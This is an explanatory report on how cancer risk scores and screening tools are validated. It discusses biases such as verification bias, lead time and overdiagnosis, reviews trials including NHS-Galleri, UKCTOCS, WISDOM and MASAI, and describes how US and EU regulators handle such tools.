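PATHFINDER 2, a single-arm study of the Galleri blood test, enrolled 35,878 adults aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer, according to LabMedica's *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening* (2026). The researchers could estimate the test's sensitivity, 39.3%, only because they also followed people who tested negative. The estimate is based on about 440 cancers, so it is accurate to within about five percentage points. A study of a test for all cancers can find that many cases among about 32,000 people, but a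 study of a test for pancreatic cancer alone would need hundreds of thousands.

### How acting on a flag changes the score

Once doctors act on a tool's flags, patients' outcomes no longer show what would have happened without it. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people and, if nobody intervened, 20 of them and 40 unflagged people would be diagnosed with cancer within a year. Its sensitivity is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

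Now suppose that all 1,000 have a scan, and the scans find another ten slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms for several years, if ever. The study would count 30 cancers among the flagged people and 40 among the rest, and report a sensitivity of 43%. If surgeons also removed precancerous growths from five of the 20 people who were about to develop cancer, those five would count as false alarms, and the figure would drop to 38%. The two effects shift the figure in opposite directions, and no one can separate them without a comparison group whose flags were not acted on.

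The silent run should therefore come first. It gives the only estimate of accuracy that the tool itself has not affected.

### When flagged people get more checks

The ten extra tumours are an example of verification bias, which arises when researchers check flagged people for cancer more thoroughly than unflagged people. The bias can be large even when researchers invite everybody to be checked.

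Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an integrative 54 biomarker-based risk identification model*, studied adults in Taizhou, China. They started with 54 blood markers and 26 questionnaire and examination items, and built a model that uses age, sex, smoking and four of the markers to predict a person's chance of developing lung, liver, stomach, bowel or oesophageal cancer within five years. They set two cut-offs using one group of participants and applied them to a second group, classifying 4,200 people as high risk, 16,326 as intermediate risk and 3,910 as low risk.

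The researchers then offered lung scans, abdominal ultrasound and endoscopy. Of the high-risk group, 68% came, compared with 32% of the intermediate group and 38% of the low-risk group. Over 90% of those who came had the lung scan and the ultrasound, but only about 45% had an endoscopy, the test that finds stomach, bowel and oesophageal cancers.

Uneven attendance like this inflates the estimated sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the high-risk group, 0.5% of the intermediate group and 0.2% of the low-risk group have an undiagnosed cancer. These rates correspond to 42, 82 and 8 people, so the high-risk group contains 32% of the cancers. If the tests find every cancer among those who attend, they find about 29, 26 and 3, and the high-risk group would appear to contain 49% of the cancers.

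Cancer rates among the people who attended avoid this problem, because each group has its own denominator, but they depend on who chose to come. Zhao and colleagues found that high-risk people who attended had more risk factors, including smoking and raised tumour markers, than those who stayed away. They acknowledge that this difference, together with the low uptake of endoscopy, may have introduced selection bias and exaggerated the effect.

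Screening detected cancer or a precancerous growth in 9.64% of the high-risk group, five times the rate in the low-risk group. For oesophageal cancer the rate was 16.84 times as high, but the evidence for that ratio is much weaker. A rate of 2.04% in the high-risk group implies about 0.12% in the low-risk group, which is one or two of the 1,492 low-risk people who attended. One more case among them would have cut the ratio by a third or more.

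The study's most reliable result came from local health records and did not depend on invitations. Zhao and colleagues followed the second group for a median of two years, during which 163 people developed one of the five cancers. The high-risk group made up 17% of the people and had 79 of the 163 cases (48%). The paper's headline figure of 50% differs slightly because it is the model's five-year forecast, not a count of cancers.

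Researchers can limit verification bias in three ways. They can give everyone the definitive test, as in the New York colonoscopy data behind ColAI, but for a rare cancer that means scanning hundreds of thousands of healthy people. They can follow everyone through a registry for long enough that most missed cancers cause symptoms. Or they can test a random sample of unflagged people and scale up the results, but for a rare cancer the sample would usually contain no cases. If 30 in 100,000 people have the cancer, a random 1,000 would include fewer than one case on average.

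### Can-SAVE, prospective or retrospective?

It is not always clear whether doctors acted on a model's flags. Can-SAVE, from the Russian company Sber AI, ranks adults by their risk of any cancer, using more than 700 features derived from the diagnosis and service codes in their medical records. *Medical intelligence solution for population-based oncology prevention* (Filonenko, Kokh and Blinov, 2025) evaluated it on the records of over 2.5 million adults in five Russian regions. When it selected 1% of the population, it could identify 3.7 to 5.4 times as many people with cancer as the existing check-ups would with the same number of examinations. In a 12-month study, it raised the number of cancers detected by 91%.

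Filonenko and colleagues call the 12-month study retrospective, but the team has also described the 91% as the result of a year-long prospective pilot among 426,000 patients. The number means something quite different in a retrospective study than in a prospective one.

If the study was retrospective, the model ranked people in past records, and doctors found the extra cancers anyway by some other route. The result would show that the model ranks people well, but no patient would have been diagnosed earlier because of it. If the study was a live pilot, doctors found more cancers by examining people they would not otherwise have examined. That would be stronger evidence of practical value, but it would introduce verification bias, and some of the extra cancers might have been found within weeks without the model. Such near-term cancers are a concern here because the developers hid only the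 last 30 days of records before a diagnosis.

A registered plan would show whether a validation is prospective. Prism's registry entry describes the study as observational and prospective, and lists its start date, cut-offs and outcomes.

### Randomising

Neither silent deployment nor a single-arm study can show that a programme helps people. When a scan finds a tumour early, the patient lives longer after diagnosis even if treatment changes nothing, because the diagnosis came sooner. A randomised trial removes this problem by comparing everyone in two groups that differ only by chance, and counting late-stage cancers or deaths in each from the day of randomisation.

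The size of the trial depends heavily on whom the researchers randomise. At Prism's 99.5% cut-off, PPV in the simulated programme was 2.81%. If we assume for illustration that doctors would normally find 80% of those cancers late, and that regular scans would halve the number found late, the late-stage rate among flagged people would fall from 2.25% to 1.12%. A trial would need about 2,050 flagged people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Prism flags about 4,700 people in a million at this cut-off, so the researchers would have to score some 870,000 people to find enough, assuming that everyone flagged agreed to take part.

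If the researchers instead randomised the whole population, offering Prism to half and usual care to the other half, late-stage cancers in people Prism does not flag would dilute the same benefit. The late-stage cancer rate would fall only from about 61 to 55.5 per 100,000, and the trial would need over three million people in each group. Randomising only flagged people therefore requires far fewer participants. Its drawback is that the researchers know the control group is at raised risk, and if people in that group learn they were flagged, some will arrange their own scans, making the comparison less clear.

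A blood test for many cancers can be tested in a smaller population, but the result may still be unclear. The NHS-Galleri trial randomised 142,250 people and missed its main goal of reducing stage 3 and 4 cancers combined, the trade magazine CLP (2026) reported.

When a tool removes care, the trial has to check for harm by measuring the rate of interval cancers. In MASAI, a randomised trial of mammogram reading, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and the interval cancer rate was no worse than with standard double reading, according to *TRUST* (2026), a paper on software that would clear low-risk mammograms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* notes that the NHS is about to start recruiting for its own trial, EDITH. Interval cancers take up to three years to appear in a British programme, so the safety results of such a trial come long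 after the savings in staff time.

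## Has letting a risk score choose who is screened been shown to help?

No randomised trial has yet shown that fewer people die when a model chooses who is screened than when a simpler rule does. The closest evidence comes from trials that used blood tests to decide who has a scan, or risk calculations to decide who is screened or how often. Several of these trials found more early cancers, but that alone does not show benefit, because screening can improve cancer statistics without helping any patient.

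### How screening flatters the figures

Lead time is how much earlier a cancer is diagnosed because of screening. Suppose a woman's tumour would cause symptoms at 67 and kill her at 70, and no treatment can change that. Without screening, she lives for three years after her diagnosis. If a scan finds the tumour when she is 64, she lives for six years after it. Among women like her, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100%, but they would all still die at 70.

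Screening also finds slow-growing cancers more easily than fast-growing ones, an effect called length bias. Suppose that 100 fast and 100 slow cancers start each year, and that a scan can detect a fast one for six months before it causes symptoms and a slow one for four years. A single scan of everybody would then find 50 fast and 400 slow cancers. If 20% of people with fast cancers and 80% of people with slow ones survive five years however doctors find them, five-year survival would be 73% in the group found by the scan and 50% in a group diagnosed through symptoms. Length bias could be stronger for a model that reads health records, because a slow tumour has more time to leave traces in them.

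Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers without screening, 60 of them at a late stage, and those 60 patients die within five years. If screening finds another 50 cancers, all harmless, and changes nothing else, five-year survival rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of cancers found late falls from 60% to 40%. The same 60 people still die, and another 50 have treatment they did not need. The people a records model flags tend to be older and to have other illnesses, so more of them would die of something else before a slow tumour caused harm.

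A randomised trial that counts cancer deaths avoids all three problems, because the count starts at randomisation and harmless cancers add no deaths. But Nitzan Rosenfeld of Barts Cancer Institute estimates in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results* that such a trial could take close to two decades, by which time the technology would probably be obsolete.

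Counting late-stage cancers is quicker. Researchers have to compare the number in each group, because overdiagnosis can lower the share of cancers found late, as in the example above, but not the number. The number of late-stage cancers was the main outcome of NHS-Galleri, the trial of the Galleri blood test in England. According to *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, no earlier screening trial had used it as the primary endpoint, so researchers have little experience of judging what a given result means for patients.

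### NHS-Galleri: an accurate test that missed its goal

Galleri reads methyl groups, which are chemical marks on DNA fragments. A machine-learned classifier uses their pattern to predict whether a person has cancer and in which organ, as McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains. The result determines who goes for scans and other tests.

*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results of a trial that invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England. Of these, 142,250 joined, gave blood and were randomised. Staff asked everyone who joined for blood once a year for three years, but tested the samples from only half and stored the rest. If someone in the tested group had a positive result, a nurse told them and referred them to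 hospital through the NHS's urgent cancer route. Nobody was told their result was negative. The researchers counted cancers through the national registry until July 2025.

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,801 of 197,146 tests were positive and that 937 of those led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, a PPV of 52.0%. Specificity was 99.55%. The PPV is this high partly because about one test in 65 was followed by a diagnosis of any cancer within the year. For pancreatic cancer alone, at 30 cases per 100,000, the same likelihood ratio of 69 would give a PPV of about 2%.

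Some of the false alarms may have been early signs of cancer. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 received a cancer diagnosis in the following two rounds, and in 44 of them the cancer was where the test had predicted. Sensitivity was much lower than specificity. The test detected 37.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the first round, and about 27% in each of the next two.

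The trial's main goal was to reduce stage III and IV cancers of 12 types that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. The researchers had expected about 20% fewer of these late-stage cancers in the tested group. They found that 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had one of these cancers, a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

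Within the combined figure, stage IV cancers fell, but stage III cancers rose by more. The table gives the researchers' counts by stage, which differ slightly from the main result because each person appears only once.

| 12 chosen cancer types | Blood tested | Blood stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |

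The results also changed from one round to the next. In this table, a ratio below 1 means fewer cancers in the tested group.

| Rate ratio | First round | Second round | Third round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III and IV | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
| Stage IV only | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |

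The tested group also had 21% fewer diagnoses after an emergency visit to hospital (225 against 286). Patients diagnosed that way tend to do worse.

### Two readings of the same result

Sasieni and colleagues argue that the first round picked up a backlog of stage III cancers that had not yet caused symptoms. In the control group, some cancers like these would have been found later, at stage IV. With the backlog gone, late-stage cancers began to fall in the second and third rounds. If that is right, an established programme would do better than a three-year trial.

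Lead time makes the first part of this argument plausible. A man might have a stage III bowel cancer in 2022 that causes no symptoms and would not send him to his doctor until 2026. The trial records a late-stage cancer if he is in the tested group but nothing if he is in the control group, because counting stopped in 2025. Screening can therefore raise the count of late-stage cancers for a few years even if it harms nobody.

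Charles Swanton, one of the chief investigators of the NHS-Galleri trial, emphasises on the trial's website a reduction of more than 20% in stage IV cancers. He says this is clinically meaningful because the outlook is much worse at stage IV than at earlier stages. That figure comes from the second and third rounds. Over the whole trial the reduction was 14%, with a confidence interval that reaches 1, the value for no reduction. Under the statistical plan, the researchers had to stop formal testing once the trial missed its main goal, so the stage IV results are descriptive.

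Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London told the Science Media Centre that GRAIL, the company that makes the test, had misrepresented the overall picture by leading its press release with a secondary result. He calls the explanation for the extra stage III cancers speculative, and expects wide use of the test to divert scans and biopsies from patients with symptoms. He also says, in Pulse's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer*, that a rise in early-stage diagnoses can reflect overdiagnosis.

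Other critics focus on whether health systems should use the test now. The editorial published with the trial gives an "unambiguous 'no'" to using it for population-wide screening, as quoted in Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test* (2026). Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, says the data do not support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026).

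The trial's data don't yet show which of these explanations for the extra cancers is right. Across all cancer types, 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group were diagnosed, a difference of 237. If the extra cancers were found early, the control group will catch up over the next few years. Any difference that persists measures overdiagnosis. Sasieni and colleagues expect that most were found early, because tumours that shed DNA into the blood tend to be aggressive.

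The critics have the stronger case on present use. Galleri would score highly on net benefit, the measure described earlier, because that measure counts every cancer found as a gain. The NHS-Galleri trial tested whether finding those cancers prevents late-stage disease, and found that it did not within three years. When the researchers added fatal cancers of any stage to the late-stage ones, the tested group still had slightly more than the control group (1,415 against 1,359).

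The trial also could not measure harm from false reassurance, because the researchers did not tell participants when their test was negative. Customers of the test could be falsely reassured by a negative result. The researchers also recorded complications after referral only if a participant or doctor reported them.

GRAIL paid for the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with a Cancer Research UK trials unit. The main safeguards against bias are that outcomes came from a national registry and that the researchers set the main goal in advance. They will repeat the late-stage analysis with another year of data, then compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last blood test. The trial is too small to measure a modest fall in deaths reliably, so the later results may also be inconclusive.

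### How far does weak sensitivity for early cancers explain the result?

To reduce the combined number of stage III and IV cancers, a test has to find tumours at stage I or II that would otherwise have been found at stage III or IV. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV may help the patient, but it doesn't change the combined number.

Galleri is least sensitive at the early stages, which are the ones that matter for this goal. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* reports that Galleri's sensitivity in an earlier case-control study was 16.8% at stage I, 40.4% at stage II, 77.0% at stage III and 90.1% at stage IV.

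NHS-Galleri's counts fit that pattern. Over the three rounds, 1,779 cancers were diagnosed at stage I or II within a year of a test, and the test had flagged 366 of them, or 21%. It had flagged about 45% of the other cancers diagnosed within a year. Neal and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity by stage, because a cancer can progress between the blood test and the diagnosis, so these shares are only a rough guide. A third of the missed cancers were prostate cancers, many of which grow too slowly to do harm, and missing those may be an advantage.

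A yearly test also catches fewer tumours early if they grow quickly. If a dangerous tumour spends a year at stage I and a year at stage II, the test has one chance to detect it at each stage. At the sensitivities above, it would catch about half of such tumours before stage III (1 − 0.832 × 0.596). If each stage lasts only three months, half of the tumours pass through both stages between two tests, so even a perfect yearly test would miss them. Galleri would then catch only about 14% of all such tumours before stage III. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations they used to plan the trial predicted a larger and quicker shift than they saw, and that later models allow for lower sensitivity and a wider range of growth speeds.

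The tested group had 88 more stage I and II cancers of the 12 types than the control group (confidence interval about 17 to 168). If each one was a late-stage cancer averted, late-stage cancers would have been 13% below the control group's 688, short of the planned 20% reduction. But some of the 88 would have been found at an early stage without the test, only a little later, and some may be overdiagnosed.

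Low sensitivity for early-stage cancer is therefore probably the main reason the expected reduction did not appear. It does not explain why late-stage cancers rose in the first round. The test is good at finding stage III disease, and the trial was short enough for lead time (diagnosing cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found) to affect the count.

### UKCTOCS: fewer stage IV cancers, the same number of deaths

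UKCTOCS, a longer British trial of ovarian cancer screening, shows what can happen after a promising shift towards earlier-stage diagnosis. It randomised about 202,000 women aged 50 to 74 between 2001 and 2005. One quarter had a yearly blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release, another quarter had yearly ultrasound scans, and half had no screening.

In the blood test group, a risk score decided who had a scan, which makes it a pre-screening tool in the sense used here. The Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm compared each woman's CA125 results with her own earlier ones, because a steady rise is more worrying than a level that has always been high. Women with a normal score had their next test a year later, those with an intermediate score repeated it after about three months, and those with a high score had an ultrasound. The whole process had a specificity of 99.8%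 and found about 86% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. A fixed CA125 cut-off of 35 units would have found about 41%.

The investigators reported in *The Lancet* in 2021 that, after a median of 16 years, the blood test group had 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers than the unscreened group. It had 10% fewer stage III and IV cancers combined, with a confidence interval that included no difference. But 296 of 50,625 women in the blood test group (0.58%) and 619 of 101,314 in the unscreened group (0.61%) had died of the disease, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

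Overdiagnosis cannot explain this result, because about 1% of the women in each group developed the cancer. The score moved some diagnoses to an earlier stage. The women diagnosed earlier may have had tumours that were likely to kill them even with earlier treatment, or too few diagnoses may have moved for deaths to fall measurably.

UKCTOCS had a larger reduction in stage IV cancers than the 14% in NHS-Galleri, but this did not lead to a measurable fall in deaths over 16 years. The comparison is imperfect because ovarian cancer is only one of the 12 types in NHS-Galleri and treatment has changed since screening in UKCTOCS ended in 2011. Sasieni and colleagues accept that how well late-stage counts substitute for deaths may vary between cancers. A 2024 *JAMA* review of screening trials found that the two were closely correlated in lung cancer trials but only weakly in bowel cancer trials.

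### Lung scans by calculated risk

In England, the NHS already uses a calculated risk to decide who qualifies for a lung scan. It invites people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked to a lung health check, where staff ask about smoking, illnesses and family history. Two models then estimate each person's risk of lung cancer. People qualify for a low-dose CT scan if their estimated risk is at least 1.51% over six years using PLCOm2012, or at least 2.5% over five years using LLPv2, a model developed in Liverpool. Those cut-offs are about 0.25% and 0.5% a year. The models weight the same history differently, so a cut-off for one cannot simply be used for the other.

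The programme rests on trials showing that the scan reduces lung cancer deaths. In the National Lung Screening Trial, which randomised 53,454 Americans with a long smoking history, three annual CT scans cut lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with chest X-rays. NELSON, a trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, found a 24% reduction among men after ten years. Both trials chose participants by age and smoking history. Much less therefore needs to be shown for the score than for Galleri or the ovarian algorithm, because the score only changes who gets a test already known to work.

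A 2013 re-analysis of the American trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that screening prevented more deaths among participants at higher risk. Researchers sorted the participants into fifths by their calculated risk of dying of lung cancer. The three highest-risk fifths accounted for 88% of the deaths that screening prevented and 64% of the people with false alarms. The lowest-risk fifth accounted for 1% of the prevented deaths, although they also met the smoking rule. For each death prevented, 1,648 people in the lowest-risk fifth had a false alarm, compared with 65 in the highest.

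In the same year, PLCOm2012's developers compared it with the trial's smoking rule among smokers from another American study. With the cut-off set so that both selected about the same number of people, the model selected 83% of those who developed lung cancer within six years and the rule selected 71%. Specificity was about 63% for both. Calculated risk also performed better than the current American rule in the 16-model comparison described earlier.

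Only one trial has measured deaths among people selected by a lung risk model. The UK Lung Cancer Screening trial used LLPv2 to choose about 4,000 people with a five-year risk of at least 5%, then gave half of them a single CT scan. After about seven years, 30 people in the scanned group and 46 in the other had died of lung cancer, a ratio of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.02). This result agrees with the larger trials but is not conclusive alone. Both groups had met the risk threshold, so the trial tested the scan in high-risk people and did not compare the score with a smoking rule.

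No trial has randomised people to selection by the score or by the rule and compared deaths. The case for the score is inferred from three well-supported findings: CT scans save lives in heavy smokers, most of the lives saved are among those at highest risk, and the models find those people better than the rule does. That support makes the case stronger than any available for pancreatic cancer.

A weakness of choosing people by risk score is that the highest scorers are often old and have lung disease. Some are too ill for surgery, and others would live only a year or two longer if cured. A programme designed to prevent the most deaths may therefore gain fewer years of life than one that scans somewhat younger people. LYFS-CT, one of the models in the 16-model comparison, addresses this by estimating how much life a person would gain from screening.

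Switching from a rule to a score also means that some people are no longer offered scans. A 50-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 20 years qualifies under American guidance, but could easily fall below a risk cut-off of 1.51%. For that person, the model serves as a rule-out test, even though the programme as a whole might find more cancers.

Newer models could use more than the questionnaire. *Validation of AI Model to Predict Cancer Risk*, from Mass General Brigham, applied a deep learning model to chest X-rays and record data from 14,737 patients. The model identified people at high risk of lung cancer whom the rules of Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, would have missed. The results of the CT trials probably apply to any of these people who smoked heavily but whose records don't show it. They are less likely to apply to those whose risk comes from something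 else, because the trials enrolled few people like them.

### WISDOM: risk decides how often women are screened

The American WISDOM trial randomised 28,372 women aged 40 to 74, half to a mammogram every year and half to breast screening based on their calculated risk. Its results appeared in *JAMA* in December 2025. The risk assessment combined nine genes, a score built from many common genetic variants, and a model based on age, family history, breast density and earlier biopsies.

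| Calculated risk | Share of women | Screening offered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | Mammogram and MRI, alternating every six months |
| Elevated | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years |
| Low | 27% | None until age 50 or until risk rose |

The first of the trial's two goals was to show that the risk-based schedule did not lead to more cancers at stage IIB or above, meaning larger tumours or ones that had usually reached the lymph nodes. After a median of about five years, the rate was 30 per 100,000 women a year in the risk-based group and 48 in the group screened yearly. The difference was 18 fewer (confidence interval 40 fewer to 4 more), so the risk-based schedule met the standard for being no worse.

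The trial did not meet its second goal, which was to reduce biopsies. The risk-based group had about 99 more biopsies per 100,000 women a year, with an interval from 18 fewer to 215 more. Most women in the group had fewer mammograms, but women at higher risk had more scans and biopsies, which offset this reduction. This is to be expected in any programme that moves screening towards people at high risk, because more testing produces more ambiguous findings.

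WISDOM is the best randomised evidence that a risk score can set how intensively women are screened without an obvious loss of safety, but it is a limited guide elsewhere. The rates above come from only about 20 advanced cancers in one group and 35 in the other. WISDOM compared risk-based screening with yearly mammograms, whereas England screens every three years from about age 50, so British women would mostly be screened more often under the same schedule. Because the trial compares whole groups, a few cancers missed among low-risk women in their forties could also be hidden by cancers caught earlier among women having MRI scans.

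The trial provides little evidence on whether women would accept less screening because of a low score, since the women who were randomised had agreed in advance to follow either schedule. However, 89% of the women who declined randomisation and chose their own schedule picked the risk-based one.

### MASAI and EDITH: removing a reading

MASAI, the Swedish mammogram trial mentioned earlier, applied a score after the screening test instead of before it. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group could also see the places the software had marked as suspicious on the higher-scoring images.

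This is rule-out use, so the measure of safety is the rate of interval cancers. Among nearly 106,000 women, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group had an interval cancer within two years, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just within that limit. The result rules out a large harm but is compatible with either a modest rise or a useful fall in interval cancers.

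Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, with almost the same share of false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Most of these would presumably have been found at a later round, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules, and doctors disagree about how many of those need treatment. The next round will help to show whether the extra cancers were mostly ones found earlier, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

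The benefit for the health service, the 44% cut in reading mentioned earlier, is clearer than the benefit for patients.

The NHS has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, EDITH, and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial covers 30 sites.

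A trial of this size could measure safety much more precisely. In the London data that Warren and colleagues used, about 3 in every 1,000 women had an interval cancer before their next invitation. If 500,000 women joined EDITH and half had their mammograms read with AI, each group would have about 750 interval cancers, and the margin of error on the ratio between them would be about 10%, compared with about 30% in MASAI. The number of sites also matters, because a cut-off that suits one site's X-ray machines may not suit another's, as the silent run in London suggested.

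### A score that only speeds up the reading

A risk score can also be used to give some women care sooner without reducing anyone else's. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried this at an American city hospital where many patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there usually read mammograms in batches after the women have gone home. A woman with a suspicious result has to come back for more images, and again for a biopsy.

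The researchers ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk from a mammogram, while each woman was still at the hospital. It flagged women above a cut-off chosen in advance to select the 10% at highest risk of cancer within a year. On certain days, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if needed, further images the same day. Flagged women who came on other days had usual care and served as the comparison group. The model gave radiologists no information about where a cancer might be.

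Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%), close to the planned share. On days when the faster service ran, 100 flagged women accepted it, and 94 of them had an immediate reading. The table compares median waiting times after the mammogram, counting only women who reached each step.

| Time from mammogram to | Faster service | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Completed diagnostic images | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
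| Biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

For women who turned out to have cancer, the median wait for a biopsy fell from 74 days to 6, but the comparison included only six women in one group and ten in the other. Waiting times for everyone else did not change noticeably.

Mirai flagged 17 of the 25 cancers found at screening. Radiologists found the other eight because unflagged women still had the usual reading. If Mirai had been used to decide whose mammograms were read, those eight cancers would have been missed at that screening. A sensitivity of 68% is too low for most rule-out uses, but it does no harm when the worst outcome for an unflagged woman is the ordinary wait.

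A drawback of the faster service was that radiologists recalled more women for further images, 31% of those who used it compared with 21.5% of flagged women on ordinary days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been more willing to ask for images when they knew that a woman was at high risk and still in the building. The days were not assigned at random, and women in the faster group had agreed to take part, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

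The study did not measure stage or survival, and a diagnosis two months sooner is unlikely to change the outcome of most breast cancers. Faster care may help more by keeping women from dropping out. On ordinary days, 9 of the 88 flagged women whom radiologists recalled never completed their diagnostic imaging, compared with 1 of 31 in the faster group.

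## Who decides that a tool has been validated enough?

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a tool, a screening committee judges whether a national programme should use it, and a hospital chooses whether to use it locally. Normally, only the screening committees look for trials like those above. A tool can therefore lawfully be used on patients on the basis of accuracy figures from old data, and some tools need no outside check at all.

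### Selling a tool in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. It treats any tool that analyses a scan as a device. Tools that read health records are less clear-cut, because Congress in 2016 excluded some software that advises doctors. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, the agency explains the four conditions for the exclusion:

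1. The software does not analyse images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
4. The professional can check the basis of each recommendation, and so need not rely on the software.

A short score can meet all four criteria. The FDA gives the example of software that uses family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status to suggest that a doctor consider more frequent mammograms. This software is not a device, so the FDA does not check its accuracy.

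Large neural networks have difficulty meeting the fourth condition. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record it used, which mattered most, or how independent its training and test data were. CATCH-FM would probably be a device for the same reasons. Any tool that sends invitations straight to patients would probably be a device too, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

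The FDA's previous, stricter guidance listed risk scores and probabilities of disease among the outputs that made software a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include predicting future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A pancreatic cancer score based on age, blood sugar and weight loss looks similar. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that more products can now be sold without FDA review. The day after this change, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

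### What the FDA accepted for Clairity Breast

Clairity Breast estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a routine mammogram. It acts as a pre-screening tool when a doctor uses the score to decide who has an extra MRI scan. The FDA (2025) authorised it under the name Allix5 on 30 May 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction* describes it as the first of its kind.

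The FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics' *Allix5* reproduces, describes one main study, which used past mammograms. The company ran the model on 77,511 mammograms from 44,112 women at five American sites that had supplied no training data. A breast cancer diagnosis followed within five years of 1,723 of the mammograms. The AUROC was 0.70, above the target of 0.64, which the company based on older models that use family history and similar information.

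For about a quarter of the 1,723 cancers, radiologists had already found something suspicious on the same mammogram, and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. A five-year forecast is no use to those women because their cancer had already been detected. Without these cancers, the AUROC was 0.66 overall, 0.68 for White women and 0.63 for Black women. The model also overestimated risk for the tenth of women with the highest scores. Their average predicted risk was 8.65%, but only 5.73% developed cancer.

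The FDA accepted the overestimate because American guidelines advise extra screening or prevention above a risk of 1.7% or 3%, so a woman told 9% instead of 6% would be offered the same care. It also required a warning about scores above 5%. That reasoning is sound for the highest scores, but the results by subgroup are harder to dismiss. When the researchers left out the cancers already present, calibration met the standard among White women and on one of the two X-ray machines, but in no other subgroup. Some of the groups were small, but Black women accounted for 28,761 mammograms. The FDA based its subgroup conclusions mostly on the results that included the cancers already present.

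Sensitivity at a cut-off can be estimated from the published risks for each tenth of women, though measuring it was not one of the study's goals. The highest-scoring tenth had 22% of the later cancers, at a specificity of about 90%. The top three tenths, roughly the women with a predicted risk above 3%, had 53%, at a specificity of about 71%.

The company did not have to show that women who received a score had fewer late-stage cancers or deaths. Officially, the tool only estimates risk, and the FDA order specifies that it does not recommend care. But a risk estimate helps only if somebody acts on it, and the most likely action, extra imaging, has uncertain benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to judge whether extra MRI or ultrasound helps women with dense breasts and a clear mammogram.

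The FDA's conditions require Clairity to monitor the tool's performance in use, look for the causes of any change and tell users the current results. Other companies that want to sell a similar tool must notify the FDA first and submit the same types of evidence.

### Selling a tool in Europe

European Union device law explicitly covers software that predicts disease, so a records model sold there for that purpose is a device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is almost always in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must review it. Notified bodies are private organisations that governments have authorised to check devices. The manufacturer has to show that the score is linked to the disease and accurate in the intended patients, but it rarely needs a randomised trial.

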